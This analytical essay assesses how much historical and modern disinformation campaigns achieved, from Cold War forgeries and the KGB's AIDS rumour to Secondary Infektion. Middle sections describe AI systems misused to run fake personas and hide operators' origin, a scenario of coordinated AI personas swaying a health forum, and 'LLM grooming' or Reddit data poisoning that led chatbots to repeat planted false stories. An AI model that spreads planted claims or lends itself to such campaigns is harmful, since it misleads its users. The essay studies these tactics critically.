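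The idea came from Austria, where divers had found chests of counterfeit British pounds and Nazi forging equipment in Lake Toplitz. Czech television planned a programme about two lakes near the West German border, and the film crew needed the interior ministry's permission. The ministry first closed the area, using troop movements as an excuse. One night Bittman and his colleagues went out on the Black Lake in an inflatable raft, sank four chests in shallow water and covered them with mud. Bittman, a keen diver, then joined the film crew as a helpful ministry official. The crew searched for a week, came across real Nazi explosives in the other lake, and then found the chests. Officials took the chests away at once, in case they held explosives too.

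The chests held blank paper. The StB hadn't found enough suitable documents in Czech archives, and in June it asked Moscow for help. The ministry announced the find in July with no documents to show. The KGB's courier delivered sacks of German papers only in September, just before the interior minister, Lubomír Štrougal, presented them at a press conference on the 15th. The papers concerned Germany's annexation of Austria and its spying on Italy, its ally. The plan was to mix in forgeries, but such a late delivery can't have left much time for that, so the documents may have been largely genuine even though their discovery was staged.

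Journalists had good reasons to believe the story. A film crew that knew nothing of the plot had seen the chests come up and would have answered any reporter's questions honestly. The Toplitz find and the real explosives made the story plausible. The genuine papers from German files would also have stood up to expert examination, and a minister vouched for them in person after Bittman coached him the night before. Czech, Soviet and then Western media covered the find, and the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal speculated about what the papers might be.

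The StB counted the Western press stories and declared the operation a success. West Germany extended its time limit, to 1969, but Bittman later wrote that it would probably have done so anyway. He also told Walton that his real aim was to make a nuisance of himself, which he kept out of the paperwork.

Most forgeries did much worse. StB officers counted a forgery as successful if nobody detected it, and Bittman admitted that this was rare, according to Korbel's review of Bittman's *The Deception Game* (1972). Neptun seems to have been an exception, since Bittman described it himself after defecting. The officers' standard was strict, because a paper can print a forged letter long before anybody proves it false, and the correction may reach fewer readers. But Bittman was in a good position to know how often forgeries were detected, and had little reason to play down his old department's skill.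 Detection also put later forgeries at risk, since editors who knew of earlier fakes would look harder at a new letter.

### Planted articles by the thousand

In India, the KGB could often pay editors instead of deceiving them. According to KGB files that Mitrokhin copied, it had ten Indian newspapers and a press agency on its payroll by 1973 and claimed to have planted 3,789 articles in 1972 (Outlook India, *Indira's Foreign Hand*). Another Outlook India article, *Those Hollow Russian Dolls*, gives the peak as 5,510 in 1975, or about 15 a day. Both totals come from the second volume of *The Mitrokhin Archive*, which Mitrokhin wrote with the Cambridge historian Christopher Andrew.

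Ten papers could have produced the 1975 total by each running three such items every two days. But the KGB counted the items itself, and Outlook India points out that socialism was the prevailing ideology in India at the time, so officers could have claimed credit for any report with a socialist slant. Articles in papers on the KGB's payroll are also weak evidence of what other editors would have printed, and those papers' readers may already have leaned towards Moscow.

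Andrew concluded that the KGB overestimated its influence. It spent 10.6 million roubles to support the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and undermine her opponents, yet it failed to foresee the backlash after she imposed a state of emergency in 1975. Two years after the KGB planted a record number of articles, Gandhi lost an election by a landslide to a coalition under Morarji Desai, whom the KGB had been trying to keep out of power since at least 1962. But Andrew thought the KGB had magnified Gandhi's fears of American plots against her. If he is right, the campaign may have influenced Gandhi herself even though it did little to win over voters.

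### Secondary Infektion

Secondary Infektion was a Russian operation that posted forgeries online from 2014 into 2020, without a staged discovery like Neptun's. It usually invented a leak, such as a letter about an American plot to overthrow a government, posted it on a forum and then spread versions in other languages. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) documents at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms and forums, including more than 250 suspected forgeries. The investigators, who worked for Graphika, a company that maps online networks, could not establish which Russian organisation was responsible.

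Almost none of this drew any measurable response. The operators opened a new account for nearly every post and abandoned it within an hour, which made them hard to trace but prevented any account from gathering followers. Their forgeries were often careless. They put a fake text about Swedish election interference on a copy of the politician Carl Bildt's blog but left the original headline, which was about Syria. Readers mocked the stories in the comments or called the posters Russian trolls. Nimmo and colleagues suspected that the operators might have had quotas for output but no targets for audience. Platforms had probably deleted some posts before anyone collected them, but a story that spread widely would have left traces in the press, so the missing posts were probably failures too.

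One leak did spread widely. Shortly before Britain's general election in December 2019, the operation released what appeared to be genuine papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States. The operators posted them on Reddit, tagged politicians and journalists on Twitter, and then emailed political activists. The papers became an issue in the campaign when Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, presented them at a press conference.

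The authenticity of the leaked documents must have helped, because journalists could check them and ministers could not simply call them fake. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that genuine leaks can have far more impact than social media posts. But we can't tell from this one case how much of the difference came from the documents, because the operators also had an ongoing election campaign to exploit and approached politicians and activists directly instead of waiting for strangers on a forum to notice.

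### The Breakout Scale

People investigating a campaign like this in progress can't measure changes in opinion and seldom know what the operators wanted, but they can usually see how far a message has travelled. Nimmo's Breakout Scale ranks operations by whether their messages have spread beyond the place where the operators planted them.

| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 Polish tweets in 2017 that died out within two hours |
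| Two | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network that got reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | An Iranian fake website's story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly ran |
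| Five | A politician or celebrity repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other action, or calls for violence | Two opposing rallies in Houston that the Internet Research Agency organised in 2016 |

Most of Secondary Infektion's output belongs in Category Two because it appeared on many platforms but didn't spread on any of them. The trade documents reached Category Four when the press reported them and Category Five when Corbyn publicized them.

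Neptun would have started at Category Four, because Štrougal's press conference put it straight into the mainstream media. It reached Category Six, the highest, if the papers from the lake led West Germany to extend its time limit, but not if Bittman was right that Bonn would have done so anyway. Placing an operation in Category Six can therefore require answering the counterfactual question that Nimmo was trying to avoid.

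An operation can also rank high on the scale and achieve little. The Houston rallies are in the top category because the operators told people to bring guns, but fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 opponents turned up, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo says that the scale measures potential impact. The French think tank SKEMA Publika considers spread important only as far as it helps to estimate how much an operation changed, compared with what would probably have happened without it (*Maps Without Destinations?*, 2026).

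The scale can also understate quiet operations. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a firm selling political influence had used Claude to run fake personas for clients. The personas built relationships inside online communities and didn't try to go viral, so the operation would rate low on the scale however well it worked. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes also measuring conversations between people and AI systems and how far personas become part of a community.

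### Fake witnesses

Personas like these could fix Secondary Infektion's main weakness, which was that its operators had no followers because they threw every account away. Keeping thousands of accounts active by hand would have taken a large staff, but AI can do much of that work. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of cooperating AI agents that imitate how people behave in a community and adapt as they go. Their paper is a forecast, so it can't show that such groups already work, and they regard the eventual impact as undecided.

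*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), published by NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, describes how such a group might turn people against heart medication. In its scenario, five personas join a Reddit forum of 120,000 people with health anxiety. One poses as a worried medical insider and another as a frightened patient. A wellness coach suggests natural alternatives, a sceptic raises reasonable objections for the others to answer, and a former sceptic says he has changed his mind. After seven days the campaign has reached 85,000 people, 347 of them are repeating its claims, and searches for natural heart supplements are up by 35%.

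Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia call this a demonstrated capability, but they don't say whether anyone tried it on real users or how they obtained the figures, so it is safer to read it as an illustration. They also argue that Western governments should build similar offensive tools, which gives them a reason to present the technology as powerful. Even by their figures, about 0.4% of the people reached repeated the message.

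AI makes it easier to make a planted story look independent. In the Cold War, other newspapers had to repeat the story first. Now five AI personas who seem not to know one another can repeat it in one evening. A fake institution can also make a story look independent. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russia-linked accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank that claimed to work with well-known scholars, including Noam Chomsky. *OpenAI выявила российскую ботоферму, использовавшую ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news article, describes operators who wrote prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of this in its English and German output. They commented under real people's Substack posts to draw attention to the institute, and made logos and profiles for dozens of Telegram channels.

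The measured reach of live AI campaigns is uneven. The Rybar tweets all came from a single prompt, so their view counts probably differed so much because some accounts had far more followers than others.

### Planting stories for chatbots

A chatbot with web access combines the sources it reads into a single answer, so a planted story can reach the user without an editor accepting it. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argued that a Russian group of websites called the Pravda network was trying to plant stories this way (Meduza, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, 2025). Researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming". The sites only repost material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

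The network had more than 190 sites when a French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers removed the network from their training data. The Decoder reported that one of the sites drew fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Writing for machines would explain this mismatch, but so would a contract that pays by the article. Secondary Infektion's operators also kept posting for six years with almost no readers.

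NewsGuard put 15 false stories from the Pravda network to ten chatbots, which repeated them about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, criticises that test for withholding its full set of questions, using obscure prompts designed to get round safety filters, and counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. The study's own test put 13 questions, five adapted from NewsGuard's, to four chatbots eight times each. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet.

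Nearly all those citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story and that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a "data void" and take it as evidence against grooming. That conclusion goes too far, because an outlet that invents an event also creates a void. No honest reporter will have written about the event, and when a chatbot cites the invented story because it finds no other source, the outlet has succeeded in planting it, whatever the operators intended.

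Later tests have disagreed just as widely, mostly because the researchers chose different questions.

| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | About 33% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, both well known and obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
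| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian operation | 3,000 | 17% served the operation's aim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims that mainstream media had barely covered | 256 | 70% repeated the claim, and 27% gave it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

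The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), is also the most reassuring. It used a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports and put them to five leading models. The answers matched Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time on questions drawn from the propaganda, and less often on ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models did present the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher figures in earlier work to small sets of questions chosen by unclear methods.

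The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that tracks disinformation sites, studied only data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked models about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore, such as Russia's capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which had not happened. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim they were asked about in roughly 70% of answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those answers, and Mistral did so in 20%. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence to reporting the capture as fact.

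GDI's figures are compatible with Greene and Shapiro's. Models usually use good reporting when they can find it, but often repeat a planted story when they find nothing else. Neither study shows what share of real users' questions are about topics where only a planted story is available. That share is probably small, since people seldom ask about obscure villages.

The Demos result lies between the two. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency. *AI Manipulation*, by Miller, who co-wrote the study, reports that 16.6% of answers served the operation's aim and another 30.9% used its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The remaining 52% or so refuted the claims directly, a figure given in InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки*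 (2026). The study also found 437 links to the operation's content across a cluster of sites that supported one another, a version of the Cold War chain of citations that search engines can read. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts that chatbots go along with invented stories about one time in six when asked leading questions, but denies that this proves Russia built the sites with AI in mind.

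Few of these studies compared chatbots with search engines, which are the usual alternative for someone checking a rumour. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent state falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than a first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links below them. A careful user may therefore be harder to fool with a chatbot than with Google's links, though someone who reads only the AI summary may be easier to fool.

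Forged sources can still mislead AI chatbots. Pro-Russian sites spread a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point* and alleged that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after treatment. Meta's chatbot attributed the story to the magazine, which had never run it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

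A small group can sometimes plant a false story. In June 2026 members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI systems seeded false reports that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search feature repeated them, according to the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). The story's absurdity probably helped, because no newspaper had a reason to report that the two men did not have rabies, but it also made the story easy to recognize as false.

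A government that controls most of the writing in a language has a more lasting advantage. In a 2026 *Nature* study, models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, links the result to state control of the media that supply training data. NPR and NewsGuard tested only in English, so models may perform worse in other languages than their results suggest.

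Blocking known propaganda sites may not stop AI models from repeating the sites' claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the planted claim as before, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but other sites may already have copied the claims. Fact-checks could be a better defence because they add reliable sources where there are few. Morgan Wack, who led the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI tools give more false answers where poor sources outnumber reliable ones, and his research suggests that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

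A planted claim reaches a chatbot's user only if the user asks about it. Operators could prompt people to ask by spreading the claim on social media first, so that those who go to a chatbot to check it find only the sites that the operators have prepared. The AI companies hold the records that would show how often this happens, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that they publish the totals.

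## The AIDS rumour: how much did the KGB and the Stasi add?

Most planted stories disappeared before anyone measured how readers responded to them. But pollsters did later ask people whether they believed something like the KGB's claim that the American military had created AIDS, and many did. Writers who think disinformation can change minds on a large scale often give this case as their best example. But some Americans were blaming their government for AIDS before the KGB is known to have published anything on the subject, so we can't tell from the number of believers how many the KGB persuaded.

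### Where the rumour came from

Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and scientists took two more years to firmly link it to a virus. Nobody knew then where the virus had come from. Many of the first American patients were gay men, drug users and Haitian immigrants, who had little reason to trust the authorities.

The American gay press was soon accusing the government of causing AIDS, according to *Die AIDS-Verschwörung* (Selvage and Nehring 2014), a study of the Stasi's part in the campaign. On 9 July 1983 the activist Charley Shively repeated a theory in Boston's *Gay Community News* that AIDS came from an African pig virus that the CIA had brought across the Atlantic to use against Cuba. He also suggested that the government might have built the virus, citing Donald MacArthur, a Defense Department official who had told Congress in 1969 that scientists might one day make a germ that the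 immune system couldn't fight.

Real scandals made such ideas easier to believe. From 1932 to 1972, American health officials watched syphilis progress in 399 poor black farm workers without telling them that penicillin could treat it. In the 1950s, the CIA tested LSD on people without their knowledge.

About a week after Shively's article, *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The letter claimed that American government scientists had collected dangerous viruses in Africa and Latin America, and that experts at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, had used this work to develop AIDS as a weapon. It warned that Pakistan would be the next testing ground. Selvage and Nehring think the KGB was behind the letter and wanted to stir up trouble between India, Pakistan and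 the United States. Geissler and Sprinkle (*Disinformation squared*, 2013) disagree with them about much else, but also think the Soviets probably conceived the letter.

The letter attracted little attention, and the KGB seems to have dropped the subject for two years. In 1986 a *Times of India* reporter asked *Patriot*'s editor for a copy and didn't get one, and London's *Sunday Telegraph* reported that *Patriot* had never published it. The copy that Geissler and Sprinkle used came from the US embassy in New Delhi, and its date, 16 July 1983, is handwritten. Other historians give 17 July.

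### The relaunch in 1985

On 7 September 1985 the KGB cabled Bulgarian state security that it was already running a series of measures to persuade people abroad that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments gone wrong. It asked the Bulgarians to spread the idea through their contacts among politicians and journalists. The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview with Selvage, calls this cable the earliest conclusive evidence of the campaign. To support the story, the KGB cited "facts" from the Indian press, meaning the *Patriot* letter, which it may have planted itself.

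By then the public was much more worried about AIDS than in 1983. In February 1985 the US government had also accused the Soviet Union of making biological weapons in breach of its treaty obligations, which gave Moscow a reason to retaliate. Selvage and Nehring cite another provocation, an article blaming the Soviets for AIDS in a magazine run by the American political extremist Lyndon LaRouche. It appeared on 18 October, six weeks after the cable, so it can't have started the campaign.

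The KGB's version reached the Soviet public on 30 October, when the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran "Panic in the West" by Valentin Zapevalov. He cited *Patriot* and repeated most of its story, and newspapers in Kuwait, Bahrain, Finland, Sweden, Peru and elsewhere soon reprinted his article. Victor Zhdanov, the head of Moscow's leading virology institute, gave a different account, telling another Soviet paper in 1985 that AIDS seemed to have come from monkeys in central Africa.

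The article helped change at least one reader's mind. John Seale, a British specialist in sexually transmitted diseases, had written in August 1985 that the virus had probably crossed from a monkey to humans. A year later he wrote in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* that Soviet articles, including Zapevalov's, had led him to take seriously the idea of a man-made virus, which he now thought "quite likely". Moscow Radio had already broadcast his new view worldwide in December 1985, presenting it as independent support for its own.

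Seale is rare direct evidence that the campaign persuaded somebody, though it persuaded him only in part. He refused to endorse the claim that Americans had made the virus, and suggested that it might equally have come from a laboratory in Moscow or Novosibirsk.

### Jakob Segal and the Harare brochure

The campaign's most effective promoter was Jakob Segal, a retired biology professor in East Berlin. He and his wife Lilli were Jewish communists who had worked with the French Resistance. Lilli had survived Auschwitz, where the SS doctor Josef Mengele selected her for labour, and later wrote a book about scientists' crimes under the Nazis. She did not find it far-fetched that government scientists might deliberately infect prisoners.

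Segal argued that scientists at Fort Detrick had joined a sheep virus to a human one in 1977 and tested the result on prisoners who had volunteered in exchange for their freedom. He claimed that some of the freed prisoners then carried it to gay men in New York. He thought the virus must be artificial because viruses don't reproduce sexually and so couldn't have combined by themselves.

Biologists had known since 1946 that viruses can recombine inside an infected cell. There was also evidence of HIV in blood from before 1977, including Soviet samples from 1974 that Segal himself mentioned in a letter. Researchers have since identified an infection in Kinshasa from 1959, over a decade before anyone could splice genes, and estimate that the main strain entered humans around 1908. Geissler and Sprinkle conclude that Segal's details made the story more impressive to lay readers but less plausible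 to experts.

In the late summer of 1986 someone distributed Segal's study as a photocopied brochure around the summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, Zimbabwe. Its title described AIDS as a home-made American evil that hadn't come from Africa. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), many Africans resented the suggestion that the epidemic had begun in Africa, and offering them another explanation became a major focus of the KGB's work. In a 1987 telegram to Sofia, the KGB reported that Segal's writings had found "considerable resonance in African countries".

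Western newspapers covered the theory too. London's *Sunday Express* interviewed Segal in October 1986. In February 1987 the West Berlin daily *taz* published a long conversation between him and the East German novelist Stefan Heym, and ten days later it ran an interview with a scientist who explained that HIV was not genetically engineered. On 30 March 1987 Dan Rather, the anchor of CBS's evening news, told American viewers that a Soviet military publication blamed AIDS on a leak from a US Army laboratory, though he said that the article offered no hard evidence. About a year and a half earlier, KGB officers had little more to cite for the story than one Indian letter.

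### What American pressure achieved

The American response came mainly from the Active Measures Working Group, which the Reagan administration had set up in 1981 with officials from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Kathleen Bailey headed it for part of the 1980s. The group mainly collected examples of Soviet forgeries and planted stories, traced where they had first appeared, and published the results for journalists and foreign governments. American diplomats also protested directly, and in September 1986 two of them visited the Segals at home in East Berlin.

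In October 1987 the State Department released a long report on Soviet active measures that covered the AIDS story and *Patriot*'s part in it. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained about the report to Secretary of State George Shultz, who visited Moscow that month. But within days senior Soviet scientists had distanced themselves from the AIDS story, and by 3 November *The Washington Post* had reported that the State Department welcomed a Soviet "disavowal".

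The Working Group's evidence made the story embarrassing, but Gorbachev had a stronger reason to drop it: he wanted arms control agreements, and the Americans reportedly refused to hold summit meetings unless the campaign ended. Selvage and Nehring found that the KGB had to stop, or at least confine itself to rumours about American military bases. The official Soviet media also had to stop, despite resistance from Valentin Falin, head of the Novosti press agency. Without the arms talks, even a well-documented report might have led only to Gorbachev's complaint.

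The Americans protested to East Germany too, and the KGB advised the Stasi to stop, but HVA/X, the Stasi's active-measures department, carried on. In 1989 its officers were still trying to interest the Bulgarians in the story. The pressure on Moscow therefore stopped the campaign's largest supplier but did not end the campaign, and nobody knows whether that pressure changed what people believed. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, admitted that the KGB had been behind the Fort Detrick story but did not mention the Stasi.

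### The dispute over the Stasi

In the same year two former HVA/X officers, Günter Bohnsack and Herbert Brehmer, claimed in their memoir that their department had been behind the writing and distribution of Segal's study, at the KGB's request. Boghardt (2009), in *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, accepted much of this and argued that East German intelligence played a central role. The article appeared in a CIA journal and was widely influential. But according to Selvage and Nehring, Boghardt's main evidence for the Stasi's role was Bohnsack's own statements in print, to other writers and in letters to Boghardt.

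Bohnsack also supplied the name "Operation Infektion", which Boghardt used in his title and has since spread across the internet. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, an article by Selvage and Nehring that includes translated documents, explains why the name is wrong. Bohnsack's office wasn't directly involved in the AIDS campaign, and the two historians found no trace of "Infektion" in connection with AIDS in the Bulgarian or East German files. HVA/X registered its operation as "Denver" on 17 July 1986, but that name covers only the Stasi's own work, not what the KGB had been doing since 1983. The mistake matters because much of the case for a powerful Stasi role depended on Bohnsack's testimony.

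Geissler and Sprinkle checked the two officers' claims against Stasi files, the papers of Segal and Heym, and participants' recollections. They found that Segal was promoting his own theory. He wrote to a leading West German geneticist, Benno Müller-Hill, who told him the evidence didn't support it. He then sent a paper to Volkmar Sigusch, a professor in Frankfurt who was editing a book on AIDS. Sigusch accepted it, asked for revisions and later dropped it. Segal also posted copies to Japan and the United States. Geissler and Sprinkle argue that he approached experts because he expected to impress them, and that someone spreading a deliberate falsehood would have had good reason to avoid experts.

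They also show how little some Stasi officers knew. On 23 October 1986 Colonel Oldenburg, deputy head of the HVA's counter-espionage department, was still trying to work out how Segal's paper had reached America. He guessed that a Californian psychology professor was related to the Segals, and misread a letter as coming from that professor. In April 1987 an informer reported that a friend of Lilli's niece had carried the paper to an American institute, and that the Segals had posted most of their copies.

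Geissler and Sprinkle conclude that the Stasi claimed successes it had not achieved, and that later writers believed the claims because they assumed the Stasi was extremely efficient. They call the result "disinformation squared", meaning disinformation about disinformation.

Geissler had a personal stake in the argument, because as an East German molecular biologist in the 1980s he had risked his career by contradicting Segal. He remembered Segal as an obstinate colleague. Selvage and Nehring object that he treated the lack of HVA documents as evidence that the HVA had done nothing, although it had destroyed or removed about 90% of its files, including the dossier on "Denver". They looked for copies in Sofia instead. In a draft plan of 3 September 1986, HVA/X promised to send the Bulgarians a "scientific study" proving that AIDS came from American weapons research. Discussions later that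 month showed that this was Segal's study.

They found other signs of involvement. The HVA's science and technology branch had registered one or both of the Segals as a contact under the code name "Diagnosis", and gave Jakob at least one piece of advice about his study before the Harare summit. An undercover HVA/X officer told a *taz* journalist that the Heym interview existed. The Stasi and the party leadership also stopped East German scientists who doubted the theory from publishing their objections. This may have helped Segal most, because his own country's experts were well placed to refute him.

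Geissler and Sprinkle (2019) replied in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* that three officers in one section had taken an interest in the rumour, and that the officers' efforts were "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". Selvage and Nehring had written that HVA/X helped to pay for a West German film about AIDS, and the filmmaker sued for defamation. In 2017 the German appeal court hearing the case found Geissler and Sprinkle's analysis persuasive.

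### Which points the documents settle

Both the 1985 cable and Primakov's admission show that the KGB ran the campaign and asked its allies to help. We know HVA/X took part because it described its plans to the Bulgarians at the time, and the file it had opened on the subject shows that its interest was real. But it registered that file almost nine months after Zapevalov's article, when newspapers on several continents had already carried the story.

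No document shows that an intelligence service told Segal what to write, and Selvage and Nehring accept this. They think he began his research on his own initiative in 1985, and that the articles in *Patriot* and *Literaturnaya Gazeta* influenced him. In September 1986 Wolfgang Mutz, the deputy head of HVA/X, told the Bulgarians that the HVA had somehow drawn Segal into the subject. Even the historians who think the Stasi played a larger role don't accept that claim, and Mutz was talking to colleagues he wanted to recruit for the campaign.

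Mutz hinted that the HVA had helped photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure, but the surviving files don't prove it. Nobody can rule out that a KGB officer spoke privately with Segal in 1985. Oldenburg's confusion doesn't settle the matter either, because HVA officers often knew nothing of their colleagues' cases, and he noted in his own report that another branch had registered the couple.

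The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the Stasi's help mattered, and the evidence favours Geissler and Sprinkle. Segal had written his study, posted it abroad and discussed it with Western editors before "Denver" existed. The KGB probably added much more than the Stasi did, since it gave him the Fort Detrick idea. If so, its greatest success was convincing one stubborn scientist, who then developed and promoted the idea without pay.

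### Following the words "Fort Detrick"

The Wilson Center article suggests a way to separate the KGB's contribution from existing rumours. Several people had already accused the US government, but *Patriot* was the first known publication to name Fort Detrick, so a later theory that names it probably owes something to the KGB, at least indirectly.

The method gives different results for the theories that circulated in the 1980s.

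| Who made the claim | When | Where the virus supposedly came from | Fort Detrick named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley Shively, *Gay Community News* | July 1983 | The CIA or the Pentagon | No |
| Anonymous letter in *Patriot* | July 1983 | Army and government scientists | Yes |
| Erika Hickel, West German Green politician | January 1985 | A laboratory accident | No |
| John Seale, British doctor | 1985–86 | An American or Soviet laboratory | No |
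| Robert and Theodore Strecker, American brothers | 1986 | US health institutes and the World Health Organization | No |
| Jakob Segal | 1986 | Genetic engineering by the US military | Yes |

Shively, Hickel and the Streckers show that people could reach the general idea of a man-made virus without Moscow's help. The Streckers thought communist scientists were partly to blame. Two years later, Robert Strecker mentioned Segal's Fort Detrick theory in a video, but only to support a view he already held.

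The marker can miss real effects, though. Seale changed his mind after reading Soviet articles but left out Fort Detrick, so he would be wrongly classified as independent. The marker can also produce false positives, because Fort Detrick was an obvious suspect. The US Senate had revealed in 1975 that a CIA chemist went there in 1960 for a toxin to kill an African leader, so someone looking for a sinister American laboratory could have chosen it without hearing of the KGB's story.

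Ideas also moved in both directions between the Soviet and American press. American officials heard that the KGB was taking material for its biological weapons stories from gay newspapers, and some gay and black newspapers then quoted the Soviet versions. In November 1985 the *Amsterdam News*, a black newspaper in New York, attributed three claims about CIA experiments to a psychiatrist, Nathaniel Lehrman. All three matched Zapevalov's article from the month before. Lehrman later disputed the paper's account, and he had his own suspicions about the CIA, so it is hard to tell what came from Moscow.

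The marker works best for tracing how the story spread in later years. In February 2018, the French edition of the Russian state outlet Sputnik was still citing Segal's theory about Fort Detrick. The marker would work badly on an AI-run campaign that gave each audience a different culprit and laboratory, because researchers would have no shared detail to follow.

### What the surveys found

American surveys show that a large minority came to believe some version of the rumour, though the percentage depended heavily on the question. In 1990 the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation, surveyed black churchgoers in five cities, and *The New York Times* and WCBS-TV polled New Yorkers. Bogart and Thorburn interviewed a random sample by telephone for *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention among African Americans?* (2005). Oliver and Wood asked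 a national sample about a related claim in 2013.

| Survey | People asked | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights organisation, 1990 | 1,056 black churchgoers | AIDS is a form of genocide against black people | 35% |
| *New York Times* and WCBS-TV, 1990 | Black New Yorkers | A laboratory deliberately created the virus to infect black people | 10%, and another 19% thought it might be true |
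| Bogart and Thorburn, 2005 | 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44 | HIV is a man-made virus | 48% |
| Same survey | Same people | AIDS came from a government laboratory | 27% |
| Same survey | Same people | The CIA created and spread HIV | 12% |
| Oliver and Wood, 2013 | 1,351 American adults | The CIA infected African Americans with HIV under cover of a hepatitis vaccination programme | 12% |

None of these questions mentioned Fort Detrick, so they don't measure how many people believed the KGB's version. Some of the 48% who thought HIV was man-made may have had in mind a laboratory accident or a theory like the Streckers'. The 27% who blamed a government laboratory were closer to the KGB's story, so that figure is a more sensible ceiling for its direct effect on this group. The true effect could be far smaller, because Shively and others had been making the same accusation independently.

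Three of the questions asked about beliefs that seem to have come from somewhere other than Moscow. The 2013 statement resembles a claim Robert Strecker was making in 1990, that scientists had put the virus into an experimental hepatitis vaccine. The 1990 questions were about a plot against black people, but the *Patriot* letter and Zapevalov's article mostly described experiments on drug users, gay men and Haitians. In the cable to Sofia, the KGB listed the first victims as homosexuals, drug addicts and Latinos. Black Americans who suspected genocide were adding a claim that these early Soviet texts didn't contain, and they had the syphilis study to draw on.

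These surveys also can't show what people would have believed without the campaign, because there is no earlier survey to compare them with and no survey of a similar group that the story never reached. People may agree with a statement that an interviewer reads out without having a settled belief in it. In 2013 only about a third of Americans had heard the vaccine story before, and 37% neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

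The KGB probably accounts for only a small part of American belief in a man-made virus. The rumour existed before the campaign, the people most likely to believe it had their own reasons to, and it was still common 15 years after Moscow stopped spreading it. The KGB probably had more influence on the details of what people believed than on whether they believed it, because it gave them a named laboratory and, through Segal, what looked like a scientific study.

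Outside the United States the estimate is much less certain. By Walton's count, major media in 80 countries had carried the story by 1987. In many of those countries few people would have read *Gay Community News*, so the KGB's version may have been the first that readers saw. It could therefore have persuaded more people there, but there are no surveys from Africa or India in the mid-1980s to test this. The KGB reported "considerable resonance", but it was judging its own work.

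### From belief to deaths in South Africa

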